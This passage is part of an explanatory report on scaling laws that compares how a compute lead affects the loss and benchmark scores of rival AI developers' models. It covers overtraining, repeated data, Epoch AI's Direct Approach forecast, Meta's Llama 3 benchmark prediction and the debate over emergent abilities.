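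Gadre and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to five small models, only one of them overtrained, and predicting the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The five small models took 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, and the larger run took 300 times as much. The prediction was off by 0.7%, as was another for a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the compute-optimal ratio. On a loss of 2, an error of 0.7% is 0.014 nats. At the compute of the 900-billion-token run, a threefold lead corresponds to about 0.074 nats on the refitted Chinchilla curve, so the forecast was accurate enough to distinguish such a lead.

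The law failed for models with only 5 tokens per parameter, which fell off the trend, and its predictions were often poor when models trained on filtered English web text were tested on code. Models trained on 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter were all roughly on the compute-optimal frontier, so mild overtraining raises loss only slightly for a given amount of compute.

### What overtraining costs at 10^25 FLOP

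Under the refit, the optimum at 10^25 FLOP is about 17 tokens per parameter. To overtrain a model by raising this ratio 25-fold at the same compute, a developer divides the parameters by 5 and multiplies the tokens by 5. The size term grows by a factor of 5^0.3478, from 0.048 to 0.085 nats, and the data term shrinks by a factor of 5^0.3658, from 0.046 to 0.026. Reducible loss therefore rises from 0.095 to 0.110 nats, a penalty of 0.016.

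This is 17% more reducible loss. With the refit's compute exponent of 0.178, dividing compute by about 2.4 (1.17^(1/0.178)) would raise reducible loss by the same amount.

| Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the optimum | Parameters | Tokens | Loss (nats) | Same loss as dividing compute by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 1.912 | 1 |
| 68 | 4 | 156 billion | 10.7 trillion | 1.915 | 1.2 |
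| 171 | 10 | 99 billion | 16.9 trillion | 1.920 | 1.6 |
| 428 | 25 | 62 billion | 26.7 trillion | 1.928 | 2.4 |
| 1,712 | 100 | 31 billion | 53 trillion | 1.945 | 5.4 |

A rival that trained a compute-optimal model with a third of the compute would have a loss of 1.932 nats, only 0.005 behind the leader's 25-fold overtrained model. The gap would be 0.020 if the leader's model were also compute-optimal. The threefold lead in compute makes little difference to the loss here, but it still benefits the product because the leader's model is much smaller. A compute-optimal model with the same loss of 1.928 would have about 200 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the leader's.

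In the formula, the last column is the same at any scale, but it depends on which fit is used. DeepMind's original fit puts the optimum at about 76 tokens per parameter, so a model trained on 428 tokens per parameter is only 5.7 times past it. The penalty is then 0.005 nats, equivalent to dividing compute by about 1.3.

Some real models go well beyond this. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens. This is 1,875 tokens per parameter, about 100 times the refit's optimum for the model's compute. According to the refit, Meta could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the compute, but only with a larger model. This estimate is rough because 1,875 is about three times the highest ratio that Gadre and colleagues tested.

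### Repeating data

The 25-fold overtrained model needs 26.7 trillion tokens. A developer without that much good text must either train a larger model on fewer tokens or train on the same text for more than one pass, or epoch. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the amount of web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold.

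In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying how often the text was repeated. At a fixed compute budget, up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as fresh text. They modified the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of tokens with a smaller, effective number. If a developer has U unique tokens and trains for R epochs, then

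effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

where R*, about 15, sets how fast repeated tokens lose their value. Four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 epochs 10.6 times, and no number of epochs is worth more than about 16.4 times. (A similar correction discounts parameters in models too large for their data.)

This law wrongly implies that another epoch can never hurt, which matters for compute leads. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With a standard recipe, loss eventually rose as they added epochs. Even when they chose the best number of epochs for each model size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, which means learning details of the training text that do not help with new text.

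Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size that had seen only fresh text. If a repeated run did as well as one on U_eq fresh tokens, the value of a repeated token was

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where D is the total number of tokens, repeats included. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs. That is four to five epochs for a model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300. Four epochs is therefore not a universal limit.

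They also found that, at equal compute, repetition added about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte to the loss, where z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Four epochs totaling 20 tokens per parameter means three extra epochs and 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 0.6 if embedding parameters are ignored. The penalty is then 0.012 bits per byte, or roughly 0.03 nats per token. This is small for the largest models in the experiment, since a threefold compute lead at that scale lowers loss by about 0.22 nats on the refitted Chinchilla curve. At 10^25 FLOP, the same lead lowers loss by only 0.020 nats, so a penalty of 0.03 would more than cancel it. The effective-token formula gives a much smaller penalty at that scale, about 0.001 nats when combined with the refit. The two laws give similar enough results for small models but lead to opposite conclusions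 about a frontier comparison, and experiments on models of at most 361 million parameters can't show which is right.

Two runs with the same model size, unique text and number of epochs can also reach different losses. Repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, or more than one nat per token, compared with spreading the repeats out.

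### More compute on the same text

With a fixed supply of text, more compute may eventually stop helping a standard training recipe. Chai and Xiong predicted that with 500 million unique tokens, the lowest loss would come from a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Beyond that point, within the range they studied, larger models and more epochs both raised the loss, so a developer with ten times as much compute would have gained nothing from it.

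Better training recipes lower this limit. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which discourages overfitting by pulling parameters towards zero during training. They tuned it along with the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Loss then fell steadily as models grew, and the power law they fitted gave a limit of 3.43 nats, compared with 3.75 for the best standard recipe. They next trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimated that loss would approach 3.17 nats as both the number of models and their size increased. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

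These limits are extrapolations, and the last one comes from power laws fitted to the results of other power laws. But the best ensemble they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, so they also trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mix of the original data and text generated by an ensemble of eight. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

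*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) works out how to spend a given amount of compute on such methods. With 100 million unique tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35 nats, at 10^19 FLOP, and more compute raised its loss. The paper's recipe adjusts the learning rate and weight decay to the size of the run and decides when to add models to an ensemble. It reached 3.27 nats at 10^19 FLOP and just under 3.20 at 10^20.

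Tenfold compute on the same text thus lowered loss by a little over 0.07 nats. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, which assumes unlimited text, the same increase lowers loss by 0.37 nats. The reduction with fixed text was only about a fifth as large, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. The work since 2025 revises the earlier account by showing that extra compute can keep lowering loss long after ordinary repetition stops helping, if the developer changes the training recipe. The size of the gain depends on that recipe as well as on the compute ratio.

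The experiments on fixed data used between 25 million and 1.6 billion unique tokens, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model is trained on. Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb that ensembling becomes worthwhile above 1.4 × 10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 5 trillion unique tokens, this is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. This extrapolation is only suggestive, but it implies that a developer with several trillion good tokens has little need for these methods at 10^25 FLOP.

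### When lower loss makes a worse final model

A base model with a lower loss may not perform better after fine-tuning, which developers do before release, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Springer and colleagues took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on a dataset of conversations. The base model improved throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% worse on a test of instruction-following and 2% worse on science questions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. On standard benchmarks, it only matched a version with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining".

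Because all the versions came from a single run, the later ones had also trained at lower learning rates, which confounded the comparison. Springer and colleagues removed this confound by training models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, models with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Choosing the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task prevented the harm in some cases but not others. A smaller learning rate preserved the model's existing abilities but sometimes worsened its performance on the new task.

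They also proved that, in a simple two-layer linear network, enough pretraining eventually makes the fine-tuned model worse if the new task is sufficiently different and fine-tuning is unconstrained. Real language models need not behave like that network. OLMo-1B had seen 3,000 tokens per parameter by the end of pretraining. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter, the same ratio as the 25-fold overtrained model above.

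In a reply, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute the damage more to the falling learning rate than to the number of tokens. Lowering the rate during pretraining leaves the model at a sharper minimum, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more. They fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at various learning rates. When the models had learned the new task equally well, those fine-tuned at low rates had forgotten less. If this account is right, developers can reduce the damage without giving up long pretraining. Higher weight decay during pretraining may also help, since *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models pretrained with it performed better after fine-tuning.

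Roberts and colleagues likewise found that overtrained models were harder to fine-tune, but overtraining remained the best choice on their fixed budgets even after fine-tuning. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that heavy overtraining usually ruins a model, but a small advantage in pretraining loss, such as the 0.02 nats from a threefold compute lead, may disappear after fine-tuning if one base model is much more overtrained than the other.

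### What to find out about both developers

The most important facts are each model's parameter count and number of training tokens. On the refitted curve, the split between them can move the gap from a threefold lead at 10^25 FLOP from 0.040 nats in the leader's favour to 0.013 against it:

| Leader's tokens per parameter | Rival's tokens per parameter | Leader's advantage in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
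| Optimal | Optimal | 0.020 |
| 25 times the optimum | Optimal | 0.005 |
| Optimal | 25 times the optimum | 0.040 |
| 25 times the optimum | 25 times the optimum | 0.024 |
| 100 times the optimum | Optimal | −0.013 |

If two developers train with the same ratio of tokens to parameters, most of the relationship between compute and loss still holds, even if neither trains compute-optimally. An outsider estimating the loss gap would also need to know how many of each developer's tokens were unique and how it scheduled any repeats. If both have run short of text, the one with more compute gains only what its training recipe can get from further training on the same data, and a rival with less compute but several times as much good text could have the lower loss.

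## Epoch AI's Direct Approach: loss gaps as differences between texts

On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a developer with 10^25 FLOP reaches a loss about 0.05 nats lower than a rival with a tenth of that compute. One way to interpret this gap is to ask how much text a reader would need to notice it. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, turned this idea into a method for forecasting advanced AI, which their research group, Epoch AI, calls the Direct Approach.

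### Loss as entropy plus divergence

Let P(x) be the probability that a person continues a text with token x, and Q(x) the probability that a model gives to that token. The model's loss is the average of −ln Q(x) over text that people wrote. Adding and subtracting ln P(x) splits the loss into two parts:

L = average of −ln P(x) + average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, the loss of a perfect predictor. KL(P‖Q), the KL divergence, is the extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

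The entropy is the same for every model, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from another:

L2 − L1 = KL(P‖Q2) − KL(P‖Q1)

*Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) uses this difference to measure the performance gap between two models. It compares their distances from human text, not their distance from each other. Suppose people write "tea" and "coffee" equally often after "a cup of". One model gives "tea" a probability of 60% and "coffee" 40%, and the other does the reverse. Each diverges from human text by 0.020 nats, so their loss gap is zero, but they diverge from each other by 0.081 nats.

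### How much text reveals a gap

Suppose someone has two unlabelled models and wants to find out which is better at predicting human writing. They can run both on the same passage and divide the probability that the first model gives to the whole passage by the probability that the second gives to it. On average, the logarithm of this likelihood ratio grows by the loss gap with every token, so after n tokens the ratio is typically exp(n × gap). Reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the better predictor takes

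n = ln(100) / gap = 4.6 / gap

Reaching these odds takes 92 tokens, or about 70 words, with a gap of 0.05 nats. It takes 96 tokens with the refit's gap of 0.048 nats, and about 230 with 0.02 nats, the gap from a threefold compute lead. The odds compare two models as descriptions of a text that neither wrote.

The tokens' average log ratios add up even if the tokens are not independent, because a passage's probability is the product of each token's probability given the preceding ones. But the calculation assumes that the passage is typical. One long text will show the same average gap as the whole test set only if language is stationary, meaning that its statistics are the same wherever the reader starts, and ergodic, meaning that one long sample represents the whole.

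On a short passage, the log ratio can be far from its average. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, compares it to a random walk with drift. If each token's contribution varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats (an invented figure), after 92 tokens the drift would be 4.6 nats and the standard deviation 4.8. The worse model would still be ahead on about one passage in six, and passages would have to be about 540 tokens long to reduce this to one in a hundred.

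### From loss to indistinguishable text

Barnett and Besiroglu apply the same reasoning to a model and the people whose writing it imitates. They start by treating the model's reducible loss as its KL divergence from human text. That loss is 0.095 nats at 10^25 FLOP on the refitted curve.

They then imagine an ideal judge, who knows both distributions exactly and reads a text one token at a time. At the start, the judge thinks it equally likely that a person or the model wrote it. After each token the judge multiplies the odds by P(x)/Q(x), and stops on reaching, say, 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1 either way. The statistician Abraham Wald analysed this procedure in 1945. The average number of tokens the judge needs is

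tokens ≈ 0.8 × ln(9) / KL = 1.76 / KL

The factor of 0.8 is the judge's 90% chance of being right minus its 10% chance of being wrong. At 0.095 nats, the judge needs about 19 tokens. According to *Who Wrote This?* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of detecting AI text, a cruder score than the likelihood ratio can lose information that separates the two sources but cannot add any. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that such a judge can detect any difference between the distributions, however small, given enough samples.

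Human judges are slower than the ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide each update to a person's log odds by a slowdown factor s, which means the person needs s times as many tokens. On average, this is equivalent to noticing only a fraction 1/s of the evidence. They call the resulting number of tokens, 1.76 × s / KL, the model's k-performance.

The last step is to infer ability from imitation. If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's, and most games are shorter than that, the model is probably about as good as a grandmaster. Barnett and Besiroglu summarise this assumption as "indistinguishability implies competence". For scientific research, they use the length of a paper instead of the length of a game. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* puts the average paper at about 5,600 tokens.

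A model that can pass for a scientist over k tokens needs a reducible loss of 1.76 × s / k, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that loss. The table gives the results for 5,600 tokens. The three slowdown factors are roughly the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of Epoch AI's estimate.

| Slowdown factor | Reducible loss needed (nats) | Compute, refit (FLOP) | Compute, DeepMind's fit (FLOP) |
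|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 2 × 10^33 | 6 × 10^35 |
| 53 | 0.017 | 2 × 10^29 | 1 × 10^31 |
| 290 | 0.091 | 1 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |

A slower judge is easier to fool, so a higher slowdown factor lowers the compute requirement. Across this range, the requirement changes by a factor of more than 100 million.

The method is much steadier when it compares two developers, because the ratio of their k-performances does not depend on the slowdown factor, the confidence level or the absolute amount of compute. The k-performance is inversely proportional to reducible loss, so it grows as compute to the power γ. On the refitted curve, a model with ten times the compute can pass as human for 1.51 times as many tokens, and a model with three times the compute for 1.22 times as many. With a slowdown factor of 53, the leader at 10^25 FLOP would pass as human for about 990 tokens, a rival with a third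 of the compute for 810, and one with a tenth for 650. Liu, using DeepMind's fit, gives the rule of thumb that a hundredfold increase in compute doubles the length.

### The forecasts it produced

Epoch AI used the method to forecast transformative AI, which it defined as AI that would cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution if widely deployed. It used an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required k-performance and a median of 53 for the slowdown factor, both from polls of its own staff. It then combined the resulting compute requirement with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. The forecast had a median arrival date of 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

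Barnett's blog post about the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, gives a central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and a hard upper bound of 10^40.

Liu reached a very different conclusion with the same formula. He estimated the slowdown factor from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. Players were right 60 to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens, which is 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. He calculated that an ideal judge would get 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, so the slowdown factor was between 5 and 14. This estimate is rough because the game used several models and he had a compute estimate only for GPT-4. With a factor of 10, a model that could pass for human over a 4,000-word paper would need about 2 billion times GPT-4's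 compute. If GPT-4 cost $10 million, as he assumed, that model would cost 200 years of world economic output. He concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT.

The forecast also depends on the scaling law. *Now this is forecasting*, a 2024 explainer by the AI scenario research group Convergence Analysis, reran Epoch AI's code with the refitted Chinchilla parameters and got earlier arrival dates. The dates are earlier because the refit requires less compute than DeepMind's fit (about 70 times less at a slowdown factor of 53, as the table shows). Convergence Analysis also found that seemingly reasonable changes to the polled parameters could delay the median by decades.

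### The floor is not the entropy

The Direct Approach needs a model's absolute divergence from human text, which it calculates by treating the fitted loss floor as the entropy of that text. Five unusual runs moved the refitted floor by 0.07 nats. If the true entropy were that far below the refitted floor, a model that reached the floor would still diverge from human text by 0.07 nats. An ideal judge would detect the difference after about 25 tokens, and a judge with a slowdown factor of 53 would detect it after about 1,300. On that curve, no amount of compute would produce a convincing 5,600-token paper.

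The entropy of English is unknown. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how the loss of four models changed as they saw more of the preceding text. On web pages and Wikipedia, the loss kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context tested, but on poetry it seemed to level off. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studied the first 131,000 tokens of books and long scientific documents. Each doubling of the context lowered the loss, by steadily smaller amounts that showed no sign of reaching zero.

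A model that sees only a limited context therefore has a floor above the entropy. A reader of Barnett's post objected that the floor is specific to a particular architecture and dataset. Barnett replied that it should equal the entropy if the class of models is broad enough, but he conceded that there is reason to think real models would not reach the entropy, partly because their context is limited. The loss gap between two models avoids this problem because the entropy cancels.

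### What the average hides

A gap of 0.05 nats per token could come from a small advantage on every token or from an advantage of 5 nats on one token in a hundred. In the second case, the better model gives those rare tokens about 150 times as much probability. They might be the steps that decide whether a proof works, or people's names. Scheibner and colleagues found that losses on individual tokens are very uneven. With a long context, a growing share of tokens is almost perfectly predictable, while a long tail of tokens remains hard to predict.

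The average loss also covers text on many subjects. One reader of Barnett's post asked whether more non-scientific training data could keep lowering the overall loss without making a model better at science. Barnett acknowledged that the Chinchilla law came from internet text and might be a poor guide to scientific reasoning.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, raised a related objection about rare but obvious mistakes, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The formula assumes that the judge's confidence is close to the threshold when the judge stops, but one such mistake could push it far past the threshold. Suppose a model matches human text except that 1% of the time it writes a token no person would. This adds only 0.01 nats to its loss on human text, so the formula predicts that a judge needs about 175 tokens. A judge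 reading the model's own text would need about 90. Sempere did not expect the assumption about the threshold to cause much error, and the factor of two in this example is small compared with the uncertainty about the slowdown factor.

He was more wary of the assumption that language is ergodic, because texts that report new discoveries may not resemble earlier ones. Lufkin and colleagues found similar statistics at different positions within documents, which supports stationarity, but the differences in loss between documents were many times larger than the effect of context. The loss on a single paper may therefore be far from the average.

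### Does passing as human show competence?

Sempere doubted that human judges are simply slow versions of the ideal one. A judge who knew their own slowdown factor could correct for it, and people probably also mistake which source some evidence favors. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown factor with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word until they were 90% sure of its source. Liu pointed out that nobody can calculate the true probability of a human text, and suggested asking people to distinguish between texts from two language models instead.

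The choice of judge is a more serious problem. Fooling a careless reader for 5,600 tokens is weak evidence of scientific ability, because the reader may not notice an invented result or an invalid proof. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore allow the judge any tools and unlimited time. But such a judge should have a low slowdown factor, which raises the compute requirement towards the top of the table. With the factor of 290 at the bottom of the table, the refit implies that Meta's largest Llama 3 model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, could already pass for a scientist over a whole paper. That model did not automate science, so either the factor is lower than 290 or passing this test does not show competence.

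Several readers of Barnett's post also questioned whether writing a paper captures the work behind it, because a short equation can take long reasoning to find and science requires experiments as well as text. Barnett agreed that science takes more than thinking well, and said his target was reliable reasoning over long sequences. He answered the objection that important papers go beyond all earlier ones by saying that language models trained on existing text could already produce new work, such as poems.

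A system can also be capable without imitating people. A Go program can play so much better than people that it is easy to recognise. The method leaves out post-training, in which reinforcement learning can similarly make a model better at solving problems while increasing its divergence from human text.

Barnett and Besiroglu accept that a model can be competent without its text being indistinguishable from a person's, so they present their estimate as an upper bound on compute. They call the bound "soft" because developers may find a more efficient route than imitating people. Epoch AI thought the bound was unlikely to exceed the true requirement by more than a few orders of magnitude if language models remained the main approach. It adjusted for the possible overestimate by moving its estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, so that a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30.

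This argument covers only errors that make the estimate too high. If the entropy is below the fitted floor, or if a model can fool the judge without being competent, the true requirement could exceed the bound. Sempere described the result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing and the other assumptions causing little error. Barnett himself thought the method would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, though he hoped it would improve on existing models. He called its interpretation of loss "somewhat dubious" and wrote that forecasters might need benchmark results instead.

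## Meta's Llama 3 forecast: why position on the benchmark curve sets the gap

Llama 3 is Meta's 2024 family of open models. Before training the largest one, which has 405 billion parameters, Meta used loss to forecast its score on a benchmark. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the method.

### The forecast

The benchmark was ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP each, and identified the compute-optimal model at each budget. It then measured these models' loss on the correct answers, normalised for length, and fitted a straight line relating that loss to the logarithm of compute.

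The second step used a sigmoid to predict accuracy from this loss. Meta fitted it to the small runs and its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, some 80 times more than the largest small run. The 405B model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the first step had to extrapolate to 3,800 times the compute of the largest run in its data, but the second to only about 50 times. Including the Llama 2 models required Meta to assume that they lay on the same curve as the new ones, despite having a different tokenizer and data mix.

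Meta reports that the forecast was slightly too low, without giving the size of the error. After post-training, the 405B model scored 96.9%.

On the straight line in the first step, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount. A tenfold lead therefore produces the same loss gap at any scale, whereas in the Chinchilla formula the gap shrinks as compute grows. The line can't continue forever, because loss can't fall below zero, but it worked over this range.

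*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), which introduces a version of the two-step method that uses less compute, also points out that Meta's forecast covered only one selected task, ARC Challenge. According to a University of Toronto lecture, the method works on ARC Challenge, but other benchmarks are less predictable.

### The same loss gap at different points on the curve

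In the formula that turns loss into accuracy, write c for the score from guessing, u for the ceiling, σ for the sigmoid and x for s(L0 − L). The slope of the curve is then

d(accuracy)/dL = −s × (u − c) × σ(x) × (1 − σ(x))

The product σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) is 0.25 at the midpoint, 0.105 two logits away and 0.018 four logits away. A small improvement in loss therefore adds about 14 times as many points at the midpoint as four logits above or below it.

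For a larger gap, each score has to be calculated separately. The values in this table are illustrative and assume a four-option test with a ceiling of 100% and a leader whose lower loss puts it one logit ahead.

| Rival's position (logits from the midpoint) | Rival's score | Leader's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 26.3% | 28.6% | 2.2 |
| −2.5 | 30.7% | 38.7% | 8.0 |
| −0.5 | 53.3% | 71.7% | 18.4 |
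| 1 | 79.8% | 91.1% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 96.4% | 98.7% | 2.2 |

The loss gap is the same in every row, and whether it equals one logit depends on the benchmark's steepness s. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a tenfold compute lead at 10^25 FLOP produces a loss gap of 0.048 nats, which equals one logit only if s is about 21.

Meta's successful forecast is also less informative than it looks, because the curve is flat near the top. A forecast that was half a logit too low would have missed by only 1.9 points at a score of 96.9%, compared with 9 points at the curve's midpoint.

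Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, published a fit that shows the same effect with real coefficients. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. They then fitted its scores on several benchmarks with

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R0 the score before it, A the ceiling and C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. This is a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, with x = B × ln(C/C_mid), so it is a direct prediction that skips the loss. For AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they found R0 = 14.3%, A = 36.1%, B = 1.23 and C_mid = 810 GPU-hours. Tripling the compute then always adds 1.35 logits, but not the same number of points:

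| Rival's GPU-hours | Leader's GPU-hours | Rival's score | Leader's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 810 | 18.8% | 25.2% | 6.4 |
| 810 | 2,430 | 25.2% | 31.6% | 6.4 |
| 2,430 | 7,290 | 31.6% | 34.7% | 3.1 |
| 7,290 | 21,870 | 34.7% | 35.7% | 1.0 |

These are ratios of reinforcement-learning compute for one model, so they don't measure how much a lead in pretraining is worth. But on a single published curve, the gap from a threefold lead shrinks from 6 points to 1.

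### Averages are easier to forecast than single tasks

*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, a 2024 paper by David Owen of Epoch AI, tests how well compute predicts scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a collection of about 200 varied tasks. It covers eleven model architectures whose training compute spans five orders of magnitude. When Owen extrapolated to models with ten times more compute, his forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset, were off by 6 percentage points on average. His forecasts for individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by 18 points, though they were still much better than chance.

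An error of 18 points is as large as the biggest gap in the illustrative table, so a forecast for a single task across one order of magnitude of compute may be too inaccurate to distinguish a large lead from no lead.

Averages do better partly because errors on different tasks cancel and because tasks have their midpoints at different levels of loss. If the five rows of the illustrative table were five tests taken by the same two models, the leader would be ahead by 2 to 18 points on each test and by 8 points on average. As both models improved, scores would level off on some tests and start rising faster on others, so the average gap would change more slowly than the gap on any one test.

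### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Fitting a sigmoid means assuming that scores rise smoothly. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear in larger models but not in smaller ones and could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If such jumps are common, a modest compute lead could sometimes produce a very large gap that a forecast from small models would miss.

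*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a five-token answer counts only if every token is right, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently. Its score is then p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Tokens are not actually independent, but the approximation matched the published jumps qualitatively.

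Because p = exp(−loss), the chance of getting every token of an n-token answer right is exp(−n × loss). The effect of a small loss gap therefore grows with the length of the answer. If the gap of 0.048 nats applied to the answer tokens, the better model would be 1.27 times as likely to get a 5-token answer entirely right, and 2.6 times as likely to get a 20-token answer entirely right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased, but the improvement was smooth when they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model scored above chance. A short test can easily hide this, since a model with 3% accuracy has about an even chance of scoring zero on 20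 questions.

They then looked at where other researchers had reported jumps on BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, disagreed. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on one English and Chinese corpus and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with equal pretraining loss had nearly equal scores regardless of their size and amount of training, as the two-step method requires. Scores improved from the start on eight datasets. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval and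 two versions of the word-problem test GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then climbed gradually.

Du and colleagues still found this threshold on MMLU and C-Eval when they used the probability of the correct option, a continuous measure. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explain why that need not be progress. On a four-option test, a model that always answers A with certainty has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. Lower is better, but neither model's answers depend on the questions, so only a score below 0.75 shows ability. They suspected that a similar baseline was hidden in the LaMDA results and that only the largest model had beaten it.

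They also explain why the loss on correct answers, which Xia and colleagues had found to improve smoothly on BIG-Bench, can improve without raising a model's score. As a model learns how answers are usually worded, it can get better at predicting both the correct and the wrong options, but its score rises only when it starts to tell them apart. Meta's first step uses this same kind of loss, so it can show steady improvement in models whose accuracy has hardly moved.

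The scoring explanation fits arithmetic and other tasks where a long answer must match exactly. It fits MMLU less well, because there the probability of the right option itself stays at chance for a while. Du and colleagues found that scores bend upward at a loss threshold and then rise gradually, so their evidence doesn't show abilities arriving all at once. If the scoring hides the trend, a forecaster can recover it with a smoother metric or a larger test. If the trend itself bends, a forecaster can't tell from models above the threshold how fast scores will rise below it, so somebody has to train a model that has passed the bend. Meta's older Llama 2 models could serve this purpose.

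The 2.2 nats figure doesn't carry over to other developers' models, since it depends on the corpus and tokenizer. Later work supports the idea of a loss threshold, at least in small experiments. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found that models of most sizes learned to recall earlier sequences at about the same pretraining loss, although the smallest model needed a different loss on one measure. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but not all. One kind of jump remains when models differ only in their random starting point, and some learn a task while others don't.

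### A ceiling cannot be read from data below the bend

Forecasters also need to know the score at which the curve flattens. If a rival already scores 60%, then no matter how much extra compute a leader has, its lead can't exceed 5 points with a ceiling of 65%, or 40 points with a ceiling of 100%.

The formula that Cheng and colleagues fitted shows why early data can't settle this. Well below the midpoint it is approximately

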